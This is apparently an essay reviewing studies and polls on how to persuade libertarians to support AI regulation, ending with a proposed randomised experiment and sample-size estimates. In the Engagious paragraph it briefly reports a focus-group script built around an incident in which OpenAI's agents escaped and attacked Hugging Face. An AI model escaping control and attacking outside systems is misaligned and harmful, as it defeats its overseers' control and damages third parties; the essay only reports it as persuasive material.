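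Arguments about care and fairness can persuade conservatives as well as liberals. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) asked 375 people to rate their opinions on nine issues from −100 to 100, and asked again a week later. Both liberals and conservatives who read arguments about care and fairness moved about nine points towards the position argued for, compared with people who read no arguments.

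People who valued care and fairness more also moved further, by about 10.7 points for each extra point on the five-point questionnaire. The libertarians in the 2012 data average 2.9 on these values and the liberals 3.7, which implies that libertarians would move almost nine points less than liberals and so would hardly move at all. This estimate is rough, because the conservatives in the experiment scored only 3.2 and still moved as far as the liberals. It suggests that stories of suffering are a poor way to reach libertarians, but it is little evidence about arguments from rights, which the experiment didn't test separately.

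### Tests of messages about AI

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI risk and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

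This is discouraging for campaigns about extinction, but it doesn't test the libertarian argument, because none of the six themes was consent, rights or uncompensated costs. The method also ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still change some people's minds.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, a new script replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, and participants found catastrophic risk much more believable. Conservatives grudgingly accepted government action, though they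 preferred specific measures, such as a duty to report incidents, to "more regulation".

Engagious gives no sample sizes and had no control group, and the August script differed in other ways too. If the result holds for libertarians, the main obstacle to persuading them may be premise 1, that the danger is real, and a well-documented incident may work better than any moral argument. Quoting AI executives, as the plaintiffs in San Francisco do, would then be more likely to impress liberals than people on the right.

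Polls show wide support for regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties. An AI Policy Institute poll, reported in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, found that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats would support a formal review of the most advanced models before release. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that left-right ideology poorly predicts the rules people want, and that people who see AI mainly as a risk more strongly prefer rules that favour safety.

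These figures are not evidence of what libertarians think, because libertarians are too small a share of the public to change the totals much. Echelon Insights (2025) classified voters by their answers to 18 questions and found that only 5% were economically conservative and culturally liberal. If libertarians are 5% of the public and 65% of the public wants more regulation, support among everyone else would be 68% if no libertarians agreed and 63% if all of them did.

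The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks its results down by party, age and use of AI. Its 1,320 respondents would include about 66 libertarians, and the margin of error for a group that small is about 12 percentage points.

Distrust of government doesn't identify libertarians either. A poll by the free-speech group FIRE, *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, and the same percentage were concerned about government regulation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. Many people who worry about regulators evidently aren't libertarians, and many still want regulation.

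### Libertarians who already support regulation

Some libertarians do favour restricting AI. One of them explained why in a post on an online forum. The author wrote that libertarians dislike regulation because it usually slows technology down, but that someone who expects a particular technology to kill everyone within a decade or so will want it slowed down. The author argued that governments needn't understand or solve the problem, because the purpose is to give researchers more time. The author also said they knew several others who thought the same.

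This is a consequentialist argument, with no mention of consent or compensation and no claim that the developers are aggressors. So even this libertarian's support for regulation is no evidence that Soares's framing works.

The author also remarked that libertarians who support AI regulation tend to be more pessimistic than its other supporters. A reader pointed out that this could be a selection effect. Suppose that among both libertarians and other people, estimates of the chance of catastrophe are spread evenly from 0 to 60%. If other people support regulation once their estimate passes 10%, but libertarians only once it passes 50%, the average estimate among supporters will be 55% for libertarians and 35% for other people. Data on supporters alone would not reveal that the two groups have the same range of opinions.

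Testimony from volunteers generally overrepresents people who were persuaded, because those who weren't rarely write posts about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a similar problem at a Harvard talk about a book on AI extinction. Among 89 people who answered surveys before and after the talk, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. But people who attend such a talk are unusual, and 93% of them already thought beforehand that the risk should be a global priority.

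### An experiment that could settle it

A proper test would randomly assign libertarians to read one of five texts of the same length. One, the control, would cover an unrelated subject. Another would present only the evidence that AI is dangerous. The other three would present the same evidence and then argue, respectively, that developers are harming people, committing aggression against them, or imposing costs on them without compensation. The evidence-only text is essential because, if it changed as many minds as the other three, the libertarian framing would be adding nothing.

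Finding enough libertarians is the main practical difficulty. Suppose participants rate their support for restricting developers from 0 to 100, the ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and a text raises support by four points, the most that any climate message achieved. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, a study would need about 610 people per group, or 3,050 across five groups. If libertarians are 5% of voters, the researchers would have to screen about 61,000 people.

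Asking for people's opinions before and after they see the argument would reduce the number of participants needed. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, about 220 people per group would be enough, which would mean screening 22,000. Detecting a difference of only two points between the effects of two framings would take four times as many people.

The screening should record both whether people call themselves libertarians and their views on economic and social issues, since the two methods pick out different people. It should also ask about their moral values directly. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) did this in climate experiments with 3,455 people, comparing messages matched to each person's top value with messages matched to a guess based on their ideology. For AI, this approach could show whether the aggression text works best on people who think like Rothbard and the cost text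 on people who think like economists. Liberals and conservatives should read the same texts, because if an argument persuades everyone equally, its appeal to libertarian values may not be what makes it persuasive.

The researchers would need to measure several outcomes, since a libertarian can agree that developers are wronging people and still oppose every law against it. Participants should say how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they think developers are wronging anyone, and whether they would support a court order, compulsory insurance, a licensing agency or a ban. They should also be able to donate part of their payment to a group that campaigns for restrictions, because the climate messages changed opinions without increasing donations. Finally, they should read the objection that the state's remedy is worse than the problem and answer again a week later, since libertarians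 outside an experiment would soon hear that objection from one another.
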